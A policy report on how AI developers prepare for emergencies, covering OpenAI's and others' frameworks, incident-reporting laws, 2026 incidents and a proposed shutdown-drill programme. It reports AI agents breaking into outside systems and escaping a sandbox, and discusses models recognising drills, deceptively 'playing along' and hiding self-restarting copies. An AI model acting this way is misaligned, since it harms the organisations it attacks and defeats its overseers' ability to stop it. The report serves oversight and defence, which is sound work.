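In December 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, promised to hold safety drills. Sixteen months later it announced that it would give them lower priority. An emergency at an AI developer might involve a model helping somebody make a weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), or an agent (a model that carries out tasks on computers by itself) breaking into another company's systems. Somebody then has to notice the problem, judge how serious it is, restrict or stop the model, and tell the authorities. A nuclear plant's staff go through much the same steps in an emergency, but AI developers have no equivalent of the federally evaluated exercise that American plants hold every two years.

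### OpenAI's safety drills

OpenAI (2023) promised emergency drills in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy under which it tests models for catastrophic risks. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, was to call for the drills, with a recommended minimum of one a year. They would help the company work out its default response to fast-moving emergencies and build "muscle memory". OpenAI also wanted to find out how to stress-test that response against its own business and cultural pressures.

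That last aim was unusually frank, because a company about to release a product has strong reasons to explain away a warning. A drill is one of the few ways to watch managers handle a warning that would cost them money. But OpenAI committed itself to little. The yearly minimum was only a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership made the final decision on the committee's proposals unless the board overruled it. In the same part of the policy, OpenAI promised independent audits of its model evaluations. It did not promise outside evaluators, a passing standard or published results for the drills, so it could have kept its promise by holding one private discussion a year.

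OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that April. The tenth entry in its change log is "Deprioritize safety drills". OpenAI said it was moving to "a more durable approach" of continuously assessing its safeguards and red-teaming them (attacking them to find weaknesses). Nothing else in the document requires a drill, though "deprioritize" doesn't necessarily mean "stop".

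There is a reasonable case for the change. A yearly drill soon goes out of date at a company that releases models every few months, and its staff forget what they practised, as lifeboat crews do. Red-teamers can attack the safeguards every week, and each successful attack shows engineers a flaw to fix.

Red-teaming mostly tests whether safeguards hold, while a drill tests what people do after they fail. If red-teamers try 1,000 ways of getting an OpenAI model to explain how to grow a dangerous virus and two of them work, OpenAI learns that it has two weaknesses to fix. It doesn't learn whether anyone with the authority to restrict the model would answer the phone if a stranger reported a third at 3:00 on a Sunday. Red-teaming also doesn't show how executives behave under commercial pressure, which OpenAI wanted to examine in 2023.

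The 2025 framework's possible measures of a safeguard include some that test people, such as how long staff take to fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's refusals) and how quickly human monitors detect misuse and act on it. Another is a study of whether users with the relevant expertise understand an automated monitor's warnings and act on them before significant harm occurs. With a set time limit and an independent scorer, each of these would be a performance test. But OpenAI presents them as illustrations, not as a definitive list of what it will do. Once a model reaches "High" capability, the lower of the framework's two danger levels, OpenAI does require security staff on call around the clock and procedures for returning systems to an earlier state.

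In May 2026 OpenAI added a third document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies alongside the Preparedness Framework. It summarises an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Warnings may come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press. Staff then decide whether the event is a safety incident and how severe it is, alert the right teams, contain it, look for the root cause and check whether the law requires a report. Afterwards OpenAI may hold a retrospective "if needed", whereas a nuclear operator must hold a critique after every evaluated exercise.

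The document does not mention drills or exercises. This is a notable omission, because OpenAI defines "loss of control" in it as including the inability to shut a model down. The company assesses that risk by how capable, autonomous and deceptive a model is. Yet a perfectly obedient model could be hard to stop if nobody had an up-to-date list of the computers it was running on, and no test of the model would reveal that. OpenAI also promises to assess the framework at least once a year, but the assessment is about whether the document is adequate, so it need not involve anyone trying to carry out the plan. (The full response plan may contain a programme of exercises that the summary leaves out.)

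### What other developers have written

Anthropic made a more specific promise in the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said it would write procedures for several kinds of incident and run exercises on them. Its examples were pausing training because a model had reached a capability threshold, responding to a security breach involving model weights, and dealing with a severe flaw in a released model, if necessary by restricting access. The promise was easier to check than OpenAI's because Anthropic named the emergencies, but it did not say how often it would hold the exercises or whether anyone outside the company would see the results.

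Anthropic has since changed the rule that the first of those exercises would have practised. In 2023 it committed to pausing whenever its models outgrew its safety measures. The third version of its policy abandoned this commitment, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts grades nine developers for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Anthropic now promises to delay development as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors. It argues that the level of risk depends on what several developers do, so strict measures by one company alone could be counterproductive.

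The new rule is harder to rehearse, whether or not that argument is right. Under the old rule, managers had to compare a test result with a threshold. Now they must also judge how far behind their competitors are, probably from poor information, and anyone who wants to carry on has an extra argument for doing so.

The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges to pause. OpenAI, for instance, still says it will halt development of a model that reaches its "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. But it may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protection, as long as it says so publicly and stays more protective than the competitor. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system has begun to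 erode before governments have put a durable alternative in place.

Anthropic's current policy requires an outside review of risk reports that cover its most capable models and are heavily redacted. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, whether its analysis is rigorous, and whether the redactions are justified. This should catch weak reasoning, but it is a review of documents, and the earlier examples of nuclear plans show how much such a review can miss.

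Google DeepMind has written more about detecting trouble than about responding to it. Version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework proposed an automated monitor to read a model's written reasoning once the model could reason well enough to undermine human control. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute described the proposal as an early sketch of a plan without technical details. A monitor helps only if somebody acts on its alarm. On the Deepwater Horizon, the bridge crew acknowledged several gas alarms without sounding the general alarm. In its 2026 report, the institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. The company would have to answer that question to run even a simple tabletop exercise.

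Meta has promised to publish a description of how each of its most advanced systems should behave, including accepting shutdown, and then to report how well the system matches that description. The results would be useful to whoever has to switch a model off, but they would not show whether Meta's staff would give the order in time.

Three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, have signed an industry commitment to set up emergency procedures with clear responsibilities and to make improvements after incidents. According to the Future of Life Institute, none has published its own safety framework, so outsiders can't tell what those procedures are.

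### Laws that require reports

Legislators have concentrated on making developers report incidents. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Companies can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to help show that they comply. It sets deadlines for a first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health or property.

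California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It also requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to such incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting limit.

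None of the three requires a developer to hold a drill. OpenAI seems to read California's law and the European code this way, since the Frontier Governance Framework it wrote to meet them describes no drills.

These deadlines are much longer than the 15 minutes that an American nuclear operator has to notify its state and county. Some of the difference makes sense, because a county needs time to start an evacuation, while a state office can do little about an AI incident in the first 15 minutes. A more serious weakness is that the American deadlines for AI developers run from when the developer discovers the incident or determines that one has occurred, so a developer that takes two months to notice an incident can still report on time. Nuclear operators also have a time limit for recognising the emergency.

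Outsiders will also learn little about individual companies from California's reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives them and, starting in 2027, will publish only anonymous, combined information. That information may show that response times are poor across the industry, but it won't identify which companies respond poorly.

California's law could also expose an unworkable plan through employee reports. Future of Life Institute notes that the law requires developers to provide an anonymous channel for employees to report serious public dangers, and to give whoever files a report monthly updates on the investigation. An engineer could use this channel to report that nobody could actually carry out the shutdown procedure, but only if the engineer already knew about the gap and it was dangerous enough to qualify.

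### Who says they have held a live drill

In April 2026, the Future of Life Institute sent nine AI companies a survey asking which of five elements of an emergency response capability they had in place, including "at least one full live emergency response drill/simulation in the past 12 months". Five companies returned the survey. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral did not.

Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, ticked the box for a live drill. OpenAI and Anthropic chose "Other" and wrote their own answers. The published responses contain no answer to this question from Google DeepMind or Meta.

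| Element of emergency response | Z.ai's answer | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Return a released model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, tested in the past year | Yes | Can do so rapidly; did so in a real incident in 2025 |
| Restrict a model's abilities quickly, tested in the past year | Yes | Can do so; mentions no test |
| Full live drill or simulation in the past year | Yes | Not mentioned |
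| Written plan with a named incident commander and a 24-hour rota | Yes | Formal plans, response leads and on-call rotas |
| Round-the-clock contacts with government agencies for particular risks | Yes | Not mentioned |

Anthropic's answer consisted of links to its scaling policy, a compliance framework and a web page on transparency.

Z.ai is the only respondent that claimed a live drill, but its answer is weak evidence. A tick doesn't show what the company rehearsed, who knew about it beforehand, how long it took or what went wrong. The wording "drill/simulation" might even cover a tabletop discussion. The Future of Life Institute recorded the same claim in its previous edition, about six months earlier. The two 12-month periods overlap, so a single drill could account for both answers. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

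The index's grades don't settle the matter either, because the panel graded six broad areas and gave no mark for drills. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai, which claimed every element of emergency response, got a D-, well below two companies that did not claim a drill. It also got an F for its preparations against existential risks, although the institute praised it for "some meaningful incident-response infrastructure". The overall grades also cover matters such as privacy, whistleblowing and benchmark scores, so they don't measure a company's readiness for an emergency.

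### What silence proves

A company may hold drills without telling the public. It might fear that attackers would learn from the results, or that a lawyer would quote bad results in court. Many companies rehearse ordinary cyberattacks privately, and AI developers probably do too. The Future of Life Institute says of its own evidence that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice when companies control what they disclose.

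If a developer doesn't mention a live drill when asked, that is much stronger evidence that it hasn't held one than if it has merely published nothing about one. Suppose, using invented figures, that half of all developers have held a live drill and that a fifth of those publish something about it. By Bayes' rule, if a developer has published nothing, the probability that it has held a drill falls only from 50 to 44 per cent. Now suppose that someone asks every developer directly, and that four-fifths of those that have held a drill would say so. If a developer doesn't claim one in its answer, the probability falls to about 17 per cent.

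OpenAI's answer falls somewhere in between. The company left every box empty, even for abilities it went on to describe, so the empty box for drills means almost nothing. But it wrote several paragraphs about its emergency arrangements, including the use of its rollback mechanism in a real incident, and a recent live drill would have fitted naturally among them. Anthropic's links are even less informative, because the company responded to every part of the question with references to policy documents and didn't really answer any of it.

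Therefore, these developers may have practised for an emergency, but they have not shown that they can respond to one. That may be all a regulator or a customer needs to know. A nuclear operator that kept all its drill results to itself would not get credit for the drills either, however good they were.

### Government tabletop exercises

American officials have rehearsed AI incidents with companies, mainly through discussion. In June 2024 the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, led the federal government's first tabletop exercise on an AI security incident. More than 50 specialists from government and industry met at a Microsoft office in Virginia. A second exercise, about an AI incident in the financial sector, followed in September at the San Francisco headquarters of Scale AI, a company that supplies training data.

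CISA used the two exercises to develop a playbook on how companies and agencies should share information about such incidents. It published the playbook in January 2025, within four months of the second exercise. Most of the corrections after Exercise Cygnus took far longer. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for agencies to add AI systems to their existing playbooks for responding to cyber incidents.

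These were sensible first steps, but the playbook is voluntary, and the exercises mainly covered protecting AI systems from attackers and sharing information afterwards. They were not designed to test whether a developer could stop its own model. Nobody had to restrict or withdraw a model while the others waited, so the exercises provide no evidence about how long that would take.

### Real incidents as unplanned tests

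Real incidents come without notice or a script, so they are in some ways better tests than any drill. But the company being tested usually keeps the records and writes the account.

The incident that OpenAI cited in its survey answer was fairly mild. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and found that the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began returning all users to the previous version on 28 April. By its own account, the full rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The rollback is good evidence that OpenAI can withdraw a model worldwide, but it took about twice as long as the 12 hours in the institute's survey. Engineers might accept more disruption if lives were at stake.

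In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, had Anthropic's model Fable 5 suspended within days of its public release, according to Future of Life Institute. Such an order is close to a no-notice test of a developer's ability to withdraw a product, with a clear starting time. It doesn't test whether the company would have noticed a danger or decided by itself to suspend the model.

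The incidents that followed mostly tested whether developers would notice a problem. Between 11 and 13 July, agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, nine days after the attack began, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it moved to contain them, according to its technical report on the incident.

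Nine days is less than the weeks outside investigators can take to trace an attack to its source, but OpenAI was in a much better position because the agents were its own. The company clearly failed to notice the attack in time to intervene. The incident is weaker evidence of how fast OpenAI can stop its agents once it knows what they are doing, because the attack was already over by then.

The delay was longer in another case. On 18 June an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the American public health insurance programme. The agent's developer learned of this in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. At least 44 of those days passed before the developer knew, and it then took between 10 and 40 days to report the intrusion, depending on when in August it found out. A reporting deadline can shorten only this second period, and only if the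 incident meets the law's definition. California's law, for example, mainly covers deaths, injuries and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways, so an intrusion that hurt nobody might not count.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests dating back to April, the Anadolu Agency reported. The public therefore learned of the oldest test at least three months after it took place. In a post on 31 August, Anthropic said it had halted its external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The date of a public statement is a poor measure of how quickly a company responded, because the company may stop an activity at once and investigate for weeks before saying anything. Anthropic's decision to pause is more informative, because it gave up work it wanted to do.

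OpenAI made a larger sacrifice in September. On 20 September it stopped a training run after an incident involving one of its agents. By 25 September it had said it would also pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Press accounts disagree about whether that incident or earlier ones led to the wider pause.

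The September decision is better evidence of willingness to stop than any drill could provide, because managers in a drill know they will not lose the work. It partly answers the question OpenAI raised in 2023 about the pressures of its business. But the company made the decision after several incidents and considerable public criticism, and had days to think. Managers might decide differently in the first hour of an incident, when the evidence is ambiguous and nobody outside the company is aware of it. The announcement also gives only the date of the decision, not the time when the last affected system stopped.

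Known incidents probably make developers look better at noticing trouble than they are. An incident is recorded only after somebody discovers it, so those that would take a year to find are still missing from the 2026 list. The average delay before discovery in the known cases is therefore likely to be shorter than the true average, and it will rise if companies find older incidents when they search their records.

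## How an AI developer could drill incident response and shutdown

An AI developer can rehearse its worst emergencies more realistically than a nuclear plant or an oil rig can, because it can stop a training run and restart it an hour later. In a shutdown drill, the developer actually stops a model, a group of agents or a training run. The drill would measure how long the developer takes to get from the first sign of trouble to a confirmed stop, which the incidents of 2026 left unclear.

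### What existing proposals say about exercises

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early proposal, lists ways to restrict a released model, from blocking one user to cutting power to part of a data centre. It recommends that each developer write a response plan and train its operators to handle events that are likely or would be very serious, as well as dangers nobody has identified yet, although such training does not test the plan.

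In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) recommend that developers set clear rules for escalating a warning and hold regular training exercises to make sure the rules work. The report covers incidents in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous AI, and it found no clear thresholds for when these should trigger an emergency response. Without a threshold, an evaluator can't judge whether staff raised the alarm too late, so a developer would have to write one before its first drill.

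Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote a "playbook" for loss of control. They call for "wide-reaching, easy-to-enact emergency response plans", and a drill is a good way to test whether a plan is easy to enact. They mainly advise limiting where a system works, which tools it can reach and what it may do with them. Those limits would also make the system easier to stop, because engineers would have fewer connections to cut.

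*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes containment in detail but recommends no drills. For accidents, such as agents interacting too fast for people to follow, it proposes automatic circuit breakers like those that halt stock trading. If a system resists its operators, the response would become steadily more severe, and each measure would stay in place until somebody had verified that the threat was gone. Circuit breakers should also "fail safe", disconnecting the system if the breaker itself fails. Engineers could test this in an afternoon by disabling a breaker. The lack of drills is surprising because Gruetzemacher argues that, without significant regulation, only developers are likely to stop a hostile system while the response can still be limited to one data centre.

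Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* comes closest to describing a shutdown drill. It proposes a "stand-down drill", in which an organisation tells its agents to stop, then checks that they have lost access to its systems and have stopped acting. An agent consists of a model and a "harness", the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. Telling an agent to stop achieves little if it can still use those tools. The drill must also cover agents working as a team, since tests of single agents can miss what a group can do.

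### A programme in four steps

The four-step programme below is original to this report. It borrows from these proposals and from nuclear, offshore and banking practice, but its scenarios and time limits are invented. It begins with the tests that need the fewest resources, because they find faults that would spoil the more demanding ones.

The first step is to test single components. An engineer takes an ordinary agent with access to a code library and a cloud account, revokes its credentials and halts its job. The engineer should time the shutdown to the agent's last successful action, not to when a dashboard reports success. Some access tokens keep working until they expire, even after the account is deleted, so the engineer should keep trying the old ones. The engineer also restores a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model partway through training. A damaged file may still load, so the engineer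 runs the model for an hour to see whether it reproduces its recorded results.

Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a start-up that had to pause testing after a kill switch failed to stop a rogue agent. The security company CrowdStrike now sells a switch that it says can end an agent's process, keep it from restarting and cut off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it's now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Any of these functions could fail while the others work, so each needs its own test. If software runs the tests every week, a developer could collect enough results in little over a year for a useful estimate of the failure rate.

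The second step is a tabletop exercise for the people who hold authority. The scenario could open at 23:00 on a Saturday, when a stranger reports that the developer's agents are attacking a payroll company. The internal monitor shows a few odd events that could be a logging fault. The next model is due out on Tuesday, and the chief executive is on a plane. The injects could follow the warning levels in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, rising from sporadic odd behaviour at level 2 to measurable harm and signs of deliberate concealment at level 4. The note-taker records which inject led somebody to order a stop, who gave the order, and whether anyone else thought the decision was theirs to make.

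OpenAI told Axios in October 2026 that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of the Axios story. But AI companies' planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, according to the story. A company could do that well without knowing who can shut down its agents outside working hours.

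Governments have held similar exercises for the officials who would receive a developer's call. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise in which a simulated committee of the US National Security Council faced an AI crisis. China's national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). A developer could invite such officials to its own exercise so that they meet the people who would call them.

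The third step is an unannounced drill on a contained workload. A small control team plants a program on a group of computers that cannot reach the internet or customers' data. At a randomly chosen hour, the program starts searching for passwords, copies itself to a second machine and schedules its own restart. Whoever is on shift sees ordinary alarms and has to find and stop the program. The control team times each stage of the response and counts the copies that the responders miss.

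The program should be a simple script rather than a model that might really misbehave, because several of the 2026 incidents began as tests. A script can't adapt, so the drill measures how well the staff and their tools work, but not how they would do against a clever opponent. In later drills, a human attacker could steer the program. If the responders call a government agency, a controller should answer and play the official. Otherwise someone outside the company might mistake the drill for a real emergency, as happened with Hawaii's missile warning.

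In the fourth step, the developer stops a real system. An engineer can halt a training run at a random time during an agreed week, then restart it from its last checkpoint. If the run uses 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, and the stop wastes three hours of work, the drill costs $60,000. A public model needs more care, so the developer can withdraw it from 1 per cent of customers, switch them to an earlier version, and widen the trial if nothing breaks, much as internet companies do when they inject faults. Evaluators record when the withdrawn model answers its last request, how many customers have a working substitute, and how long a safe restart takes.

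For each step, the developer should settle the remaining rules beforehand:

| Step | Who takes part | Pass standard | Stop rule | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component test | On-call engineers; another team scores them | Old credentials fail everywhere within 5 minutes; the restored checkpoint reproduces its recorded results | Halt if a system outside the test loses access | After every repair or change to the access system |
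| Executive tabletop | Everyone who may order or veto a stop, and their deputies | Somebody with authority orders a stop within 15 minutes of the inject that meets the written threshold | End if a real incident needs the participants | Within a month, with a new scenario and the deputies in charge |
| Unannounced drill | Whoever is on shift; only the control team knows | Every copy is inactive within 60 minutes of the first sign; a second team confirms this within 120 | Cut the power if any traffic leaves the test computers | Within three months, on a different shift |
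| Live stop | Engineers, executives, customer support, the cloud provider and customers who have agreed | The run halts, or the model answers its last request, within the time limit; every substitute works | Restore service if a safety-critical customer has no working substitute | The failed part within a month, then the whole stop |

### Where the minutes go

Stop time is the time from the first sign of an incident to the verified end of the activity:

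stop time = detection + triage + decision + execution + verification.

Detection ends when somebody notices the first sign of an incident. During triage, staff work out whether the alarm is real and how serious it is. Someone then decides to stop the activity, engineers carry out the order, and others check that nothing is still running.

Suppose a developer takes 20 minutes to notice that an agent is misbehaving, 30 to assess the alarm, 45 to reach an executive and get a decision, 15 to halt the agent and 60 to check every machine:

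20 + 30 + 45 + 15 + 60 = 170 minutes.

The developer should shorten the decision first, even though verification takes longest. The agent keeps working throughout the 45-minute decision. If the stop worked, the agent has been inactive since minute 110, and the last hour only confirms it. Suppose the first stop misses a copy one time in five. Cutting half an hour from verification would then reduce agent activity by at most six minutes on average, compared with 30 minutes for the same cut to the decision.

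If the shift leader may order a stop without an executive's approval, the decision might take five minutes. That would cut stop time to 130 minutes and the agent's active time to 70. The shift leader could also pause the agent straight away and assess the alarm afterwards, while colleagues check the machines. The agent would then be active for 40 minutes (20 + 5 + 15), and stop time would be 100. The developer would now pass the unannounced drill it would originally have failed. Detection is now the largest part of the 40 minutes, so it is the next delay to reduce.

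If a developer pauses its agents before triaging each alarm, and nine alarms in ten are false, it halts them ten times for every real incident. That is probably acceptable for internal research agents, but it may not be for a model that a hospital relies on, where a partial restriction is a better first response.

Public figures for comparison are scarce. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached the internet from a supposedly isolated training sandbox and ran for 2.5 hours. That is close to the invented case, but an agent's running time is not the same as stop time. A single total also doesn't show which stage took longest, which OpenAI would need to know to improve.

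Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time, and proving afterward what it did". If that is right, most of the difficulty comes before and after the stop, and a component test that times only the stop measures the easiest part of the response.

### Who may order a stop

O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that hijacks other customers' requests to gain more computing power. The service starts giving odd answers after 1:00. An automatic limit cuts off all but a few essential customers, and by 5:00 analysts have concluded that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the security shift leader consults the playbook and orders a full shutdown without asking them.

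That works only if the playbook gives the shift leader this power and the shift leader dares to use it. O'Brien and colleagues leave it to developers to divide up authority, but they offer some examples. Any worker on Toyota's production line can halt production by pulling the "Andon cord". Several COVID-19 vaccine trials paused when a participant fell ill, and such trials resume only after independent advisers investigate and regulators review their advice. An AI developer could likewise let one person on shift order a stop but require two people for a restart, including one who doesn't work on the product.

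The authority to stop a system should also have limits, since an attacker with one stolen account could otherwise take a service away from millions of people. One person should be able to halt internal agents and training runs or restrict a public model. Withdrawing a public model worldwide could require a second person, as long as that person is also on shift. Some failures happen too fast for staff to respond. O'Brien and colleagues cite faulty trading software that cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour in 2012, and they suggest automatic responses where the danger and the threshold are clear.

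Drills should also test how managers treat someone who stops a system unnecessarily. In some unannounced drills, the alarm should turn out to be false after the shift leader has halted the work. If managers complain about the lost time, the next shift leader will probably call an executive first, and the 45-minute delay will return.

Authority is less clear when a customer has built an agent into its own software. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* raises the question of whether the vendor or the customer's chief information officer should shut the agent down. The contract should name one of them, and a drill should include phoning that person at night.

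### Copies, customers and restarting

Stopping the agent that set off the alarm may leave copies running elsewhere. A partner company may hold the model's weights, and a cloud provider may run the model on computers the developer doesn't control. O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a full record of who has access to a model and where it runs. They also want partners to accept the developer's decisions about restricting it. During a live stop, the developer should test that record by asking each partner to confirm that its copy has stopped.

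Spot checks will probably miss a single surviving copy. If one copy remains on one of 1,000 machines, engineers who inspect 100 at random have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. They need to check every machine, including any missing from the official list. The control team can test how thoroughly the engineers search by hiding a harmless copy on a machine that people tend to forget.

An agent's actions can also take effect after the agent has been stopped. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction to another system, where stopping the agent may not cancel the payment. According to guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cited in the article, emergency controls may also need to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure running their models. Verifying a shutdown therefore has to cover unfinished instructions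 as well as running programs.

Gruetzemacher worries that a hostile system could hide copies of itself on consumer devices and restart when the news suggested that people had relaxed. This is speculative, but scheduling a task to restart an agent the next morning requires only ordinary technology. Evaluators should plant such a task in the unannounced drill and keep watching for a day after the responders report success.

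A partial shutdown does less harm to customers but may not stop the threat. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that limits how many requests most customers can make but exempts emergency services and energy companies. In another of their hypothetical cases, a company considers keeping a dangerous model available to trusted customers, but withdraws it completely after realising that attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In a drill, a red team could test a partial restriction by trying to get round it. Developers can also make partial shutdowns easier in advance. A security executive told IT Brew that companies should divide their agents into small groups, so that staff can revoke one group's access without stopping the rest.

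Customers who depend on a model need a substitute in case the developer shuts it down. The substitute could be an earlier model, ordinary software or people. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to write these arrangements into contracts. They also suggest exempting emergencies from guarantees of continuous service, which could otherwise pressure a developer to restore a dangerous model. But having a contract doesn't mean the substitute will work. If a hospital plans to return to manual scheduling, its staff should try it for an afternoon, because some of them may never have done it.

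Restarting is risky because the danger may return with the service. O'Brien and colleagues want an "extremely high bar" for bringing back a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failures, ideally with outside testing. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting systems in a "safe mode" for diagnosis until staff have verified that the threat is gone. In a drill, engineers could restart an agent without network access, compare its behaviour with earlier records and restore its permissions one at a time. Evaluators should count any skipped check as a failure, even if nothing goes wrong.

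### Objections to shutdown drills

A drill that stops a large training run would cost far less than a long pause after an incident, though developers may still object to the expense. With 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, a three-hour interruption would cost $600,000. Leaving the same chips idle for two weeks would cost about $67 million, and developers have already had to pause some of their work for weeks after incidents. A yearly drill would pay for itself if it had at least a 1 per cent chance each year of preventing such a pause.

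The case against withdrawing a public model worldwide for practice is stronger. Many customers might lose a service they need, and Ya Libnan reports that the global economy is already heavily intertwined with the building of AI infrastructure. As with lifeboats, the developer should ask how much more a full stop would reveal than a safer drill. If a trial on 1 per cent of customers would reveal nine in ten faults, a full stop is justified only if finding the remaining tenth is worth the risk.

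Retiring an old model gives a developer an easier opportunity to drill shutdown. The developer has to withdraw the model from everyone anyway, so it can measure how long the withdrawal takes and look for forgotten copies. This tests whether it can find and stop every copy it controls, though it doesn't test an emergency decision and customers have had time to prepare.

Another objection is that AI systems may recognise a drill. Somani and colleagues warn that models may behave differently in testing environments, and O'Brien and colleagues mention that a deceptive model might "play along". An agent stopping when told to in a drill is therefore weak evidence that it would stop when it had something to gain by continuing. The best response is to test methods that don't need the agent's cooperation, such as revoking its credentials or cutting its network connection. Developers also stop jobs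 for ordinary reasons, such as maintenance, and could make drills look like these routine stops to the model.

A drill can't show how a system would respond if it had learned to work around the controls. Repeated drills could make such learning more likely if records of them end up in the training data of later models. Developers should keep those records out of training data and change some details of the controls from time to time.

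Drills can't help a developer shut down a model whose weights it has released, because it can't revoke the copies people have downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme for this reason. Ya Libnan also reports that experts doubt whether anyone could turn off all AI systems. Speaking to IT Brew, Jason Rebholz, who runs a security company, compared the idea to shutting down the internet.

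The developer of an open-weight model could still practise a narrower response, such as asking the main hosting sites to remove the model and telling security teams how to detect it. Evaluators could time how long the ten largest sites take to remove it. They should call the result a removal time rather than a shutdown time, because copies on people's own computers would keep working. A tabletop exercise before release is more important, while the developer can still decide to keep the weights private.

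### Who should watch, and what they should publish

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive said the company would take in third-party evaluators to report incidents and track its safety practices. OpenAI's chief executive said his company would do the same, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). These evaluators would be well placed to witness shutdown drills. They could join the control team, choose the hour of the unannounced drill and time the response from the original logs. Because they would also see how the company works between drills, they could notice if staff seemed unusually well prepared.

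Embedded evaluators' independence will depend on who chooses them, pays them and can remove them. Experts told the Associated Press that AI companies appear to be trying to set the terms for their own safety protocols (Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026)). NPR reports that independent researchers found further incidents with OpenAI's agents, which they say the company knew about but kept quiet. An evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish might be unable to reveal a failed drill. Evaluators' contracts should let them publish drill results without that permission, after giving the company a fixed period to correct errors and repair weaknesses.

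As with covert tests at airports, evaluators could limit how much the results help attackers by delaying publication and leaving out details of the weaknesses. After perhaps 90 days, they could publish the type of system, whether staff knew about the drill in advance, the five parts of the stop time, the number of copies missed and the result of any retest. They should include failed and interrupted drills, because a company could otherwise hold ten drills and publish only the best one. A government agency could receive the full report immediately.

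Unless companies used similar scenarios, comparing their total stop times would reward those that chose easy ones. A regulator or an industry body could supply a few standard scenarios, with details that change each time. Evaluators could then compare at least one result from each company, and each company could design the rest of its drills around its own weaknesses.

American politicians have begun to propose rules for shutting down AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew. California's governor has asked experts to recommend emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models and independent checks of their effectiveness, Gulf News reports. The independent checks matter most, because a developer could install a switch and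 never find out whether it works. Lawmakers could turn either proposal into a performance test by setting a maximum stop time and requiring developers to meet it in an unannounced drill before an outside evaluator.
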